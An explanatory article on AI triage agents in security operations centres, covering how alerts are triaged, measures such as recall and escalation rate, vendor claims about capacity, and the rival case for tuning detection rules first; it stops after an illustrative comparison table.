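# The dispute over AI triage in security operations centres, and the part vendor reports play in it

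## What a security operations centre does and how AI triage works

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work begins with alerts, which are notices that a detection rule or security tool has flagged something suspicious. Someone has to look at each alert and decide whether to close it or escalate it for deeper investigation. Practitioners call this first decision triage.

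Many security operations centres (SOCs) receive more alerts than their analysts can examine closely, and a growing industry sells AI triage agents as the remedy. An AI triage agent is software that uses a large language model to gather evidence on an alert and propose or make the triage decision. Practitioners disagree over whether SOCs need these agents, whether better detection rules would remove the need, and how much an agent should be allowed to decide without a person. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell these agents.

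### From a login to an alert

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Manchester at 9:00 and from Toronto at 9:40. The cities are about 5,500 kilometres apart, so a single traveller would have had to travel at more than 8,000 kilometres an hour. Microsoft calls this pattern "impossible travel" in the documentation for Entra ID Protection, its service for spotting risky sign-ins. Other systems use similar rules. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a design for AI triage from George Mason University and the security vendor Fluency Security, escalates such a pair of logins when the places are more than 500 miles apart and the time between logins is too short for the trip.

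The rule relies on the apparent location of an internet address, which may not be where the user is. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a distant server, can make someone in Manchester appear to be in Toronto. Microsoft's related "atypical travel" detection is designed to allow for this. It ignores obvious VPNs and locations that colleagues regularly use, and it first learns a new user's habits over 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes sooner.

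Records of both logins go to the SIEM (security information and event management), which stores and searches logs and raises alerts from them. Before the SIEM can compare records from different products, it has to put them into a common format. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with international partners, gives the example of one product labelling an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". The SIEM also has to align their timestamps, because an uncorrected five-hour difference would make a genuine flight from Manchester to Toronto look impossible. It can also link the login to related events, such as a run of failed passwords, then prioritise the alert and queue it.

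### The analyst's decision

A tier-1 analyst, the most junior grade in a traditional SOC, takes the alert from the queue. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes the routine at a university SOC where researchers worked as entry-level analysts alongside students. The analyst reads the alert's details, looks up addresses and domains in outside databases, writes down the findings and decides whether to close or escalate the alert. For the Toronto login, the analyst checks whether the address belongs to the company's VPN, whether the employee has used the device before, and whether the employee is travelling. The answers are usually in separate tools, and the analyst has to copy results by hand from one to the next.

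Some of the answers analysts need are not in any tool. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One recalled a flood of unfamiliar network traffic that neither the SOC nor the networking team at the next desks could explain. The cause was a new security tool that had been installed without anyone telling the SOC.

An analyst who closes an incident in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, must choose a reason from a fixed list, and any of them could apply to the Toronto login. If the employee was using the company's VPN, the incident is a "benign positive", which Microsoft describes as suspicious but expected. If a location database wrongly placed a Manchester address in Canada, it is a false positive caused by incorrect data. If the rule mishandled time zones, it is a false positive caused by incorrect logic. If there isn't enough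 evidence to decide, it is "undetermined". If a thief had the password, it is a true positive, and the analyst closes it after the response.

Escalated alerts go to tier 2 analysts, who have wider access to internal systems and know the network better. They would check what the Toronto session did after logging in, for example whether it opened sensitive files or set up a rule to forward the employee's email elsewhere. They also choose the response, such as ending the session and resetting the password. Centres with a third tier keep it for the hardest investigations, including forensic work on compromised machines.

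Many organisations pay an outside company, which Alahmadi and colleagues call a managed security service provider, to do some or all of this work. Vendors also sell it as managed detection and response. The arrangement spares a customer the cost of building a SOC, but it changes the triage decision, because an outside analyst sees only the logs that the customer shares and may have no authority to disconnect anything. One engineer told the researchers that analysts at such providers tend to pass on a great many alerts because most of them are afraid of leaving something out. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that outside providers, though they can easily spot activity that would be abnormal on any network, may overlook subtler signs that only someone who knows the customer's network would recognise.

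### Why closing is the riskier decision

The two possible mistakes in triage have very different consequences. If the analyst escalates a harmless login, a tier-2 colleague loses some time before closing it. If the analyst closes a real intrusion, nobody may look at that alert again, and the intruder carries on. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a triage system should require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one.

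Escalating an alarm gets it a second review, but doesn't guarantee that the review will be good. Before intruders stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed detection tool raised an alarm about their malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, staff ignored it.

Their explanation is partly about trust. People who handle too many alerts that lead nowhere stop expecting the next one to matter, and they respond late or not at all. This loss of attention and trust is called alert fatigue. It links the two mistakes, because every unnecessary escalation makes a higher-tier analyst slightly more likely to dismiss a real threat.

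### Terms and measures

"False positive" has several meanings in this field. In its broad sense, it covers any alert raised on activity that is not an attack. A benign trigger is a false positive in which the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate in that environment. Alahmadi and colleagues heard of a rule that flags outdated versions of Java and fires constantly at companies that run them. Those alerts are benign triggers because the rule works as its author intended. The researchers also heard of a customer selling a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table, whose every sale set off an alert for a database attack because the rule looked for those two words. A better rule would prevent those alerts.

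*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also separates attack attempts from true attacks. Someone who guesses passwords all night without getting in is attacking, but has compromised nothing. Whether an evaluator counts such alerts as attack-related can change most measures of triage, so two products with the same published score may have been tested quite differently.

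The usual measures compare the triage decision on each alert with whether the alert was actually related to an attack. Under these measures, a missed attack is an attack-related alert that triage closed as harmless.

| Measure | What it means | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attack-related alerts that triage escalates | attack-related alerts escalated ÷ all attack-related alerts |
| Missed-attack rate | Share of attack-related alerts that triage closes | attack-related alerts closed ÷ all attack-related alerts, or 1 − recall |
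| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that are attack-related | attack-related alerts escalated ÷ all alerts escalated |
| Escalation rate | Share of all alerts that go to a human analyst | all alerts escalated ÷ all alerts |
| Negative predictive value | Share of closed alerts that really were harmless | harmless alerts closed ÷ all alerts closed |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 10 relate to attacks. A triage agent escalates 50 alerts, including 8 of those 10. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 16% and its escalation rate is 5%. It closes the other 950 alerts and is wrong about two, so its negative predictive value is 99.8%. A seller could truthfully advertise that figure, although the agent misses a fifth of the attack-related alerts.

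A program that closed all 1,000 alerts without checking them would be right 99% of the time and leave the analysts with nothing to investigate, but its recall would be zero because it would miss every attack. Tsegai and colleagues therefore insist on reading the escalation rate, which they call investigation load, together with the missed-attack rate.

Recall in triage counts only attacks that set off an alert, so even perfect recall can leave attacks undetected. Yang and colleagues studied a supercomputing centre in Illinois and found that its network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks they examined, so better triage of those alerts would not have caught those four.

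Mean time to respond (MTTR) is the average time from an alert to its resolution. Organisations differ on when they count an alert as resolved. Staff at the Illinois centre detected about two-thirds of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations took 53 days on average, so the measured time could be hours or weeks depending on the definition.

An average over all alerts also hides which ones were handled faster. If each harmless alert in the same 1,000 takes 20 minutes and each attack-related one takes 10 hours, MTTR is about 26 minutes. If an agent cuts the time for harmless alerts to two minutes, MTTR falls by more than two-thirds, to about 8 minutes, even though nobody has dealt with an attack any sooner.

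### How an AI triage agent handles the same login

The agent starts with the alert the analyst would have seen: an account name, two addresses and two times. The language model reads it and chooses a search, perhaps a request to the SIEM for the account's logins over the past month. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which then either chooses another search or stops and writes a verdict with reasons. Researchers call this loop ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

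This is an investigation because each result can change the next step. Suppose the month of logins includes no others from Toronto. The agent looks up the Toronto address and learns that it belongs to a company that rents out servers. It then searches the employee's mailbox records, finds a forwarding rule created four minutes after the login, and escalates the alert. If the first search had shown dozens of colleagues using the same address every day, the agent could have checked that it was the employer's VPN and closed the alert after two searches.

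Banstola and colleagues published a real example from their university SOC. The alert reported that a machine on the network had contacted an address linked to malware. Their agent:

1. retrieved the matching network records from Splunk, a SIEM;
2. looked up the destination in VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners, where 17 of 95 had flagged the domain;
3. searched Microsoft Sentinel for the machine's internal address;
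4. used the university's address records to identify the device;
5. found the device's owner in the staff directory;
6. wrote a report concluding that the machine was probably compromised, with the evidence attached and a recommendation to isolate it.

The agent did less well in another case from the same SOC. An alert warned of a possible database attack that used a function called REVERSE. The agent relied on the alert's label and the poor reputation of the sender's address, judged the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the web server. An analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself, which had been available from the start but which the agent had not examined. The request was for an image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

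An opposite error is harder to notice. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treated an empty search result as grounds for closing an alert, although it shows only that this particular search found nothing. Their alternative splits the work between several agents. One investigates and commits to a proposed verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge either decides or sends the case back for more evidence. The judge may close an alert only on positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or after a sufficiently complete investigation.

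Older automation cannot choose its steps this way. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs playbooks, which are fixed sets of response steps written in advance. A playbook for impossible travel might look up the foreign address, end the session if the address has a bad reputation, and otherwise open a ticket. It would follow the same steps for every such alert, and would check the mailbox only if its author had included that step. This makes a playbook predictable and easy to check, but the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a badly configured one can still treat ordinary behaviour as an attack and cut off legitimate users.

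An AI assistant uses a language model, as an agent does, but leaves the triage decision to the analyst. Copilot in Defender, Microsoft's assistant for SOC staff, summarises an incident when an analyst opens it and suggests how to classify it and what to do next. The same model can serve as either an assistant or an agent.

### How much the agent decides alone

Products called "agents" differ widely in what they may do without human involvement. Four levels of autonomy cover most of the range.

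| Degree of autonomy | What happens to the Toronto login | Who is likely to notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | The agent proposes a verdict and the analyst decides | The analyst who reads the report |
| Acts with approval | The agent prepares to close the alert or lock the account, then waits for consent | The analyst who gives consent |
| Closes alerts alone | The agent closes the alert as VPN use, or escalates it | Possibly nobody, if it closes a real attack |
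| Takes containment action alone | The agent ends the session and locks the account | The employee who can no longer work |

Published scales divide this range differently. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) puts SOAR tools that wait for an analyst's approval at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Iddya (2026), in *Introducing the AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity*, also uses a scale from 0 to 4 but puts SOAR at level 1, and describes moving towards delegating most decisions to AI as growing maturity. Iddya directs product marketing at Darktrace, which sells AI security systems. A claim that a product has reached "level 3" therefore means little unless the buyer knows whose scale it uses and which decisions the product makes on its own.

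Many SOCs have avoided automatic containment, which looks like the boldest step, for fear of disrupting the business. Target's staff, for example, had switched off their detection tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. But a wrongly locked account is easier to notice than a wrongly closed alert, because the user complains within minutes. Letting the AI close alerts without human review also saves the most work, since an analyst who must review every verdict still has to read something about every alert.

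SOAR came first and automated the steps that engineers could write down in advance. Assistants built on large language models followed. They could summarise an incident or suggest a response, and vendors soon began to let them make the triage decision too. In March 2025, Microsoft introduced an agent that reviews emails employees report as phishing, resolves the false positives and escalates the malicious ones. At the RSA security conference a year later, Microsoft (2026) extended the approach to identity and cloud alerts, the group that includes the Toronto login.

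Microsoft asks customers using its newer agent to disable any tuning rules that already resolve the alerts they want the agent to handle, because it does not examine resolved alerts. A SOC therefore has to choose between a rule and an agent for each kind of alert, and practitioners divide into three camps over that choice. Supporters of AI triage say it has become necessary because people cannot keep up with the number of alerts or the speed of attackers. Advocates of detection engineering, the work of writing, testing and tuning the rules that produce alerts, want SOCs to fix those rules before buying software to handle the alerts. Others welcome AI as an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts conclusions, provided that a human analyst supervises it and makes the decision.

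## The case that AI triage is necessary

Supporters of AI triage first argue that security operations centres are short of people, and that software could relieve the shortage by investigating alerts cheaply. Anton Chuvakin and Mathias Fuchs both made this case prominently in 2026. Chuvakin works at Google, which sells a triage agent. Fuchs leads investigations at the Swiss firm InfoGuard and teaches for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

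### Triage as a form of rationing

Chuvakin argues that triage exists only because there are too few people to investigate every alert, as Joe Lopes, who writes about security operations, recounts in *Prepare Your SOC for AI* (2026). Hospitals triage patients for the same reason, and with enough doctors they could fully examine everyone without sorting them first. Chuvakin expects AI agents to supply enough capacity for SOCs to go straight from detection to investigation.

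An analyst now spends a few minutes deciding whether to pass the Toronto login alert to a tier-2 colleague. Under Chuvakin's scheme, an agent would do the tier-2 work on every such login, including checking the employee's mailbox for a new forwarding rule. The decision to close or escalate the alert would then follow from a full investigation.

Google has a commercial interest in this change. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* advertises an agent that cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. In *Is Your SOC a "Frantic Triage Unit"?*, Chuvakin (2026) promoted a series of white papers that Google wrote with the consultancy KPMG, and announced "the era of the agentic SOC".

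Lopes has run Google's agent in a working SOC and thinks Chuvakin is right about the direction, but doubts that triage will disappear. A deep investigation costs money, so somebody still has to decide how far the agent should go on each kind of alert. Lopes calls this choice a "depth policy" and considers it the old triage decision, now made in a configuration file instead of an analyst's queue. When Lopes's team ran the agent across all its playbooks for about a month, usage was well above the forecast. The team then moved the agent to a later stage, after cheaper checks had closed the easy alerts. Lopes blames the agent's original placement, not the price of AI, but the episode shows that a SOC with an agent may still have to ration investigations, by budget instead of by analysts' hours.

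### Whether a SOC can survive without AI

In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) asks whether SOCs that refuse AI-assisted tools "can survive what's coming". TandemTrace, which sells a platform that pairs analysts with AI agents, sponsored the paper, and Fuchs uses that platform to illustrate the recommended approach. SANS advertised the accompanying webcast as a perspective "beyond vendor hype" in a notice that also promoted TandemTrace's product.

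According to SANS Institute's summary of the paper, a mid-sized organisation receives 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 750 hours, or nearly 94 eight-hour shifts without a break. Fuchs therefore treats the shortfall as a problem of arithmetic as much as of talent, since no plausible amount of hiring would close it. Fuchs recommends a hybrid in which AI investigates at machine speed and analysts keep authority over decisions, but allows that an entirely human SOC may still suit a very small organisation or a highly regulated one.

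Fuchs also cites the SANS 2025 survey of SOCs as finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The published survey report, Crowley (2025), *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, contains neither figure.

### The capacity calculation

The same sum is more informative with a lower alert count and a typical team. At 2,992 alerts a day and 10 minutes each:

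- the work takes 2,992 × 10 = 29,920 minutes, or about 499 hours;
- 499 hours is about 62 eight-hour shifts;
- ten analysts have 10 × 480 = 4,800 minutes between them, enough for 480 alerts, or 16% of the total.

The alert count comes from a survey of 1,450 practitioners, SOC leaders and decision-makers by Vectra AI (2026), which sells network detection and response software. Channel Insider's *Vectra AI Report Warns AI Gains Aren’t Boosting Resilience* gives the average as 2,992 alerts per organisation per day, down from 3,832 a year earlier. Dropzone AI, which sells a triage agent, has since attributed the number to research in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* instead.

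The 10 minutes come from Fuchs's sponsored paper, where they are an assumption about how much attention an alert deserves and not a measurement.

The team of ten comes from Crowley's survey, where it was the most common answer to how many people a SOC needs. Elastic, which sells a SIEM and AI agents to go with it, sponsored the survey, but a headcount does little to promote either product. However, the ten people do all of the SOC's work, including engineering, threat intelligence and incident response, and 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Ten people working 40 hours a week supply about 57 hours a day across a seven-day week, enough to triage only 343 alerts a day even if they did nothing else. *Why Cyber Resilience is Lagging in the AI Era*, by Vectra's product marketing manager Kimbrel (2026), reports that defenders in Vectra's survey spend 2.5 hours a day on triage. Ten analysts spending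 that long would examine 150 alerts a day, so 480 is an upper limit.

The corrections so far help the supporters, but 10 minutes may be far too long for a first look. The security company Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, commissioned a survey from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that the average organisation surveyed had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, who investigated 37%, or about 1,600. Seven people working eight hours each could give each of those alerts only about two minutes, even if they did nothing else. Either the typical look is very brief, or software already does some of the work, or respondents count alerts closed in bulk as investigated.

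Other sellers use much longer times, which make the shortage look worse. SANS Institute's *SANS AI Product Briefing Dropzone* gives 25 minutes as the human average. Elastic, describing its own SOC, gives 30 minutes, the same as Google. Prophet Security, another seller of triage agents, found an average of about 75 minutes in a survey that IT-Online reported.

| Minutes per alert | Where the time comes from | Eight-hour shifts needed for 2,992 alerts | Share ten analysts could examine |
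|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Implied by Crogl's survey | 12 | 80% |
| 10 | Fuchs | 62 | 16% |
| 25 | Dropzone briefing | 156 | 6% |
| 30 | Elastic and Google | 187 | 5% |
| 75 | Prophet Security | 468 | 2% |

The longer times describe full investigations, which few SOCs would attempt on every alert. They suit Chuvakin's argument, because Chuvakin wants agents to investigate every alert fully, but they are a poor guide to the time a SOC needs for triage as analysts now practise it.

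An average is also a poor guide to the ordinary SOC, because a few very large organisations can pull it up. In Prophet's survey, just over a quarter of organisations received more than 500 alerts a day. At 10 minutes per alert, 500 alerts would take about 10 analyst shifts, which a team of ten could almost cover if it did nothing else. But a smaller organisation may have far fewer than ten analysts and could be overloaded at 100 alerts. The calculation is strongest for large organisations with noisy systems, and it does not show that every SOC is short of capacity.

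### Reasons beyond the headcount

Supporters have other arguments, some of which would hold even in a SOC that could open all its alerts.

Analysts usually start with the alerts that a tool has labelled critical or high, and may never reach the rest. An intruder's first steps can look minor, so the label may be wrong. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, Prophet Security describes a low-severity alert that moves down the queue and turns out to be a real threat. Its agent would investigate the alert on arrival and raise the severity if the evidence justified it. This is plausible, but the value of opening low-severity alerts depends almost entirely on how often they turn out to be real threats, and Prophet gives no figure for that.

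Analysts are also inconsistent, and a tired junior at 3 a.m. may skip a search that a rested colleague would have run at noon. Anvilogic, which sells security agents, promises that triage will no longer depend on who is on shift. AirMDR's *Agentic Triage Has Crossed a Tipping Point* adds that buyers should compare an agent with the overstretched team they have, not with their best analyst. AirMDR sells managed detection built on such agents, but the point is fair, since few organisations can put an elite analyst on every alert.

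An agent that runs at all hours can still be inconsistent, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same evidence. Lopes suggests sending one alert through the agent twenty times and counting how often the verdict stays the same. An agent can also be unavailable at 3 a.m. if its model provider has an outage, so Lopes recommends a slower backup model on the SOC's own hardware, with a human as the next fallback.

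If AI made investigating alerts inexpensive, SOCs could also loosen their detection rules. Engineers often write rules that only raise an alert for highly suspicious events, to limit the analysts' workload. Suppose a strict rule raises 100 alerts a month and catches six of ten attacks, while a looser version raises 2,000 and catches nine. To catch the three extra attacks, analysts would have to investigate 1,900 more alerts, which would take about 317 hours a month at 10 minutes each. Few SOCs would accept that much extra work, but one with an inexpensive agent might. This is the only argument for AI triage that involves catching attacks that currently set off no alert. Looser rules still could not detect attacks that leave no trace in the monitoring data, as with the four intrusions at the Illinois supercomputing centre that its network alerts could not have revealed.

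The extra alerts would still produce extra work for people. SC Media's *New 2026 Agentic SecOps Report*, a white-paper notice, describes SOCs that handled 200 alerts a day and made 50 decisions before AI. With AI they handle 2,000 alerts, of which the software closes 1,700 and escalates 300. The notice calls this a tripling of the decision burden, although going from 50 to 300 is a sixfold rise. These look like illustrative round numbers, but a SOC whose looser rules produce ten times as many alerts does have to cut its escalation rate to a tenth to keep its analysts' workload level.

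Supporters also argue that hiring can't keep up with the work. Elastic says that adding analysts "does not scale with alert volume", and Prophet says that the complexity of systems grows exponentially while staff grows linearly. An organisation that spent 10 minutes on each of 2,992 alerts a day, seven days a week, would need about 87 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. The SANS Institute found in 2026 that security leaders named human capital as the main limit on funding their priorities.

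A shortage of people does not show that AI triage is a good substitute for them. Swimlane, which sells automation software, used Crowley's survey to call AI automation "non-negotiable" in its *2025 SANS SOC Survey Insights*. But in the survey, generative language tools scored 2 out of 4 for satisfaction, near the bottom of all the technologies, and SANS instructor Seth Misenar worried in a comment that managers would treat AI as a shortcut around hiring. Crowley expected the tools to improve, and AI models have advanced a great deal since July 2025, so the low scores are a better measure of that year's products than of current ones.

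Finally, attackers also use AI. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, Badlani (2026) argues that SOCs were built for adversaries who worked at human speed. Fuchs cites an average breakout time of 48 minutes, which is how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine. If an alert waits two hours in a queue, an intruder working at that average speed has reached a second machine before anyone reads it, even if the SOC reads every alert by the end of the day.

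Speed is a separate argument from volume, and it requires more of the agent. A verdict reached in three minutes doesn't stop an attacker if the agent must then wait an hour for an analyst to approve the response. The speed argument therefore holds only if the agent can contain some attacks without approval, or if someone is available at any hour to approve its actions.

### From automated triage to an autonomous SOC

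Some supporters go much further. Mitchem Boles is field chief information security officer at Intezer, which sells what it calls a forensic AI SOC platform. The research firm Gartner advises buyers to treat AI agents as aids to analysts, test them in structured pilots and keep people in the loop. In *Why the “AI SOC Agent” narrative misses the point*, Boles argues that this advice is outdated. "The future SOC isn't augmented," Boles writes. "It's autonomous, accurate, and accountable". Boles says platforms like Intezer's already triage every alert, usually escalate fewer than 4% and reach verdicts with more than 97.7% accuracy.

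If the escalation figure is right, AI triage would solve the capacity problem. Fewer than 120 of the 2,992 daily alerts would reach a person. Even at half an hour each, they would take less than 60 hours, which ten analysts could manage. The accuracy figure is less reassuring, because an error rate of 2.3% would mean about 69 wrong verdicts a day, with no indication of how many would be missed attacks.

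Boles rightly objects that Gartner's measures concentrate on analysts' efficiency, since a SOC can work faster without becoming safer. Boles proposes instead to measure coverage, accuracy, escalation rate, explanations and how quickly corrections reach the detection logic, but leaves out recall. Without recall, even a program that closes every alert unread can score well on accuracy and escalation rate.

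Automating triage and making the SOC autonomous are different proposals. If software does only the triage, people can still investigate what it escalates, write the detection rules and choose the response. An autonomous SOC would hand most of that work to software too. Jon Ramsey of Google Cloud told Witts, in *Google Cloud*, that humans will eventually support AI agents and step in only when the system encounters something new to it. Prophet, which sells automated triage, writes that the autonomous SOC "has not arrived".

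| Advocate | What software would do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Investigate alerts | Decisions, validation and context |
| Prophet Security | Investigate every alert and propose a verdict | Review of verdicts, threat hunting and rule changes |
| Chuvakin, as Lopes recounts | Investigate every alert in full, without a separate triage step | Blind review of the agent's verdicts |
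| Boles | Triage every alert and settle most of them | The few escalations and periodic review |
| Ramsey | Run most of the SOC | Cases the system has never met |

The capacity calculation supports automated triage better than it supports Fuchs's own hybrid. If an analyst spends one minute validating each of 4,500 verdicts, the SOC still needs 75 analyst-hours a day, or more than nine shifts. To avoid that workload, it has to let the agent close most alerts unchecked. Fuchs's analysts then keep authority over every decision only in the sense that they set the policy and check a sample.

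The calculation also does not show that software should respond to attacks by itself. Lopes, drawing on the security writer Filip Stojkovski, attributes the slow progress of automated response to obstacles that a better model would not remove. Important tools lack the interfaces software needs to control them, some containment steps are known only to individual employees, and organisations are wary of disruption.

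### Whether every alert needs examining

The capacity calculation shows at most that people cannot examine every alert. To conclude that a SOC needs AI triage, a supporter must also show that the unexamined alerts are worth examining. SOCs have left alerts unread for a long time. Crowley reports that staffing levels and challenges stayed largely the same over nine years of surveys. This is some evidence against the idea that a SOC cannot survive without AI, though it does not show that the unread alerts were harmless.

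Many alerts do not need a fresh investigation. Once an analyst knows that a customer runs an old version of Java, further alerts about it add nothing. Lopes describes a rule that fires every week because an engineer keeps using the root account on Amazon's cloud, which has full access, for a routine task. An agent could dismiss each of those alerts with little effort, but the SOC would do better to change how the engineer gets access, so that any further alert would be meaningful. Detection engineers base their main reply to supporters of AI triage on cases like these.

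Examining every alert separately can also miss an attack. Lopes points out that five alerts on one machine within an hour may each look harmless but together form a pattern. An agent that judges each alert alone and closes all five has examined every alert but missed the intrusion. Conversely, if an intrusion sets off five alerts, a SOC that ignores four can still catch it through the fifth.

The supporters' argument is stronger when it is based on price. In Vectra's survey, 63% of alerts went unaddressed, or about 1,885 of the 2,992 received each day. If an analyst costs a hypothetical $60 an hour, spending 10 minutes on each of these unaddressed alerts would cost about $6.9 million a year, which is worthwhile only if the organisation expects the extra scrutiny to prevent larger losses. If an agent could do the same job for $1 an alert, the cost would fall to about $690,000, and many more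 organisations would find it worthwhile. This argument supports AI triage as a good purchase for some SOCs at some prices, which is easier to defend than the claim that every SOC must have it.

The size of those preventable losses depends on how many attacks the unread alerts contain, which a SOC can estimate by investigating a large random sample of them. If a sample of 1,000 contained no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, or five or six attack-related alerts a day among the 1,885. To rule out a rate of even one a day, analysts would have to examine about 5,700 alerts and find no attacks. At 10 minutes each, that would take roughly 950 hours, or about 12 working days for a team of ten that did nothing else.

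## The case for fixing detection rules first

In the capacity calculation, the number of alerts is fixed and the question is who could read them all. Advocates of detection engineering point out that rules produce the alerts and a SOC can rewrite its rules. They see an unmanageable queue as a symptom of bad rules and poor data, and argue that software that investigates the alerts faster does not fix the cause.

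### A faster version of a broken process

*AI-enabled detection engineering*, an essay in the newsletter Frankly Speaking, calls it a bad idea to add an AI analyst to an existing queue. It says start-ups such as Prophet Security, 7AI and Dropzone AI are "optimizing an existing, broken process". It compares this to factories that replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little, because the rest of the factory stayed the same. Productivity took off only in the 1920s, after owners built new factories with a small motor at each workstation.

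That analogy supports rebuilding the SOC, which goes well beyond fixing rules, and the writer thinks most cloud-based companies could manage without a SOC. The essay recommends three products, RunReveal, Scanner and Cotool, and discloses that the writer is an early user of RunReveal. But RunReveal's built-in AI investigates alerts and closes the ones it judges to be definite false positives. This is AI triage too, though it happens in the tool where engineers write the rules, which makes it easier for them to improve a rule that produces bad alerts.

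Lopes makes a more precise case, using four causes of alert fatigue taken from Chuvakin:

- If the rule is wrong, an engineer should fix it.
- If the rule is right but the activity is routine, the organisation should change the activity, as with the engineer who keeps using Amazon's root account.
- If an alert is hard to judge because context is missing, AI can help.
- If there are simply too many alerts for the staff, the SOC has a capacity problem.

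Lopes considers only the third an AI problem. Supporters of AI triage would include the fourth as well, since they are selling capacity, but Lopes's view of the first two is hard to dispute.

Chuvakin's history of alert fatigue should make both camps cautious. In *Anton's Alert Fatigue* (Security Boulevard, 2024), he writes that a SOC analyst in 2002 would have recognised the problem, and that staff monitoring networks in the 1970s probably would have too. According to Lopes, Chuvakin's list of remedies that did not solve the problem on their own includes SOAR playbooks, but also filtering and aggregation, which are standard parts of tuning.

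Some who argue for tuning detection rules first sell security products or services. UltraViolet Cyber, a security services company, writes in *How to Measure Detection Coverage Before You Trust It* that AI agents "don't fix a broken SOC. They inherit it." Anvilogic, which argues that detection logic is still central to every SOC, sells a detection platform. Security Boulevard's *SIEM Detection is Failing* calls alert volume a "red flag" for broken architecture and argues that the platform should do more of the work, which is also what platform vendors offer.

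### What tuning involves

Tuning starts with finding the rules that cause unnecessary work. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) studied about 30 million network alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days, during which the SOC reported 42 incidents. A very small fraction of the rules caused most of the unnecessary work. Of the roughly 280,000 rules meant to prompt an investigation, only 791 fired, and about 80% of those raised less than one alert a day.

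The engineer also needs to know how often each rule's alerts turn out to matter. Lopes would make analysts choose from a short, fixed list of reasons whenever they close an alert, so that the SOC can calculate each rule's precision. The SOC would then fix or retire any rule that falls below a set threshold.

One rule in the study was meant to catch unauthorised access to the administration page of ColdFusion, Adobe's web software. It fired whenever someone requested the page, and most of its false alarms came from servers that did not run ColdFusion. With context about assets, an engineer could limit the rule to servers that have the software. Teuwen and colleagues also proposed splitting the rule in two. The first part records the request without raising an alert, and the second raises an alert only if the server's reply shows that it granted access.

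Context about users works the same way: a rule that knows the company's VPN addresses need not flag the Toronto login.

Grouping duplicates, or throttling, limits how often a rule can fire for the same source. A scanner that probes 1,000 machines then produces one alert a minute instead of 1,000 alerts, and the analyst can find the other targets in the logs. Teuwen and colleagues found that throttling was associated with 99% less unnecessary work among rules for Log4j, a widely exploited software flaw. That group contained only nine rules, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

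Retiring rules takes more care. Ten of the 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, so a SOC that deleted its oldest rules would have missed them. Overlapping rules are safer to retire. *RuleGenie* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to find closely similar rules and suggest which are redundant.

Finally, engineers test the rules by staging attacks on their own network and checking that the right alerts appear. This is slow. Anvilogic cites a 2025 survey of more than 300 security teams in which 82% blamed testing for their biggest bottlenecks.

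The best evidence that tuning works comes from an experiment at the same SOC. Teuwen and colleagues asked a tier-2 analyst to rewrite some of the noisiest rules, then ran the old and new versions side by side for 27 days. The new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a drop of 98%. On a public dataset of staged attacks, they still detected every successful attack that the old ones had. They no longer fired on a failed password-guessing attempt or on scans that found nothing, as the researchers intended. The study also covered rules that the SOC had already suppressed as too noisy, so analysts' workload may have fallen by less than 98%.

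Fixing detection rules is also recurring work. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, followed 6,859 rules over nine years and found that engineers had changed the detection logic of about 56%. A quarter to a third of rules alternated between wider coverage and fewer false positives without settling.

AI may reduce that labour. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a large telecoms operator where the bottleneck was usually keeping rules up to date rather than triage. Its AI agents wrote more than 80 new rules, and the human time needed for each fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. The operator measured this itself, and the article does not report how many attacks the new rules caught.

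### An illustrative comparison

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, and 600 of them come from three rules. If each alert takes 10 minutes, the full queue would take about 167 hours a day, including 100 hours for alerts from those three rules.

Suppose tuning removes 90% of the alerts from those three rules, and an AI triage agent would close 90% of the alerts it received and escalate the rest.

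| Approach | Alerts left for analysts | Analyst hours a day | Hours saved | Alerts the agent investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| Tune three rules | 460 | 77 | 90 | 0 |
| AI triage agent | 100 | 17 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Both | 46 | 8 | 159 | 460 |

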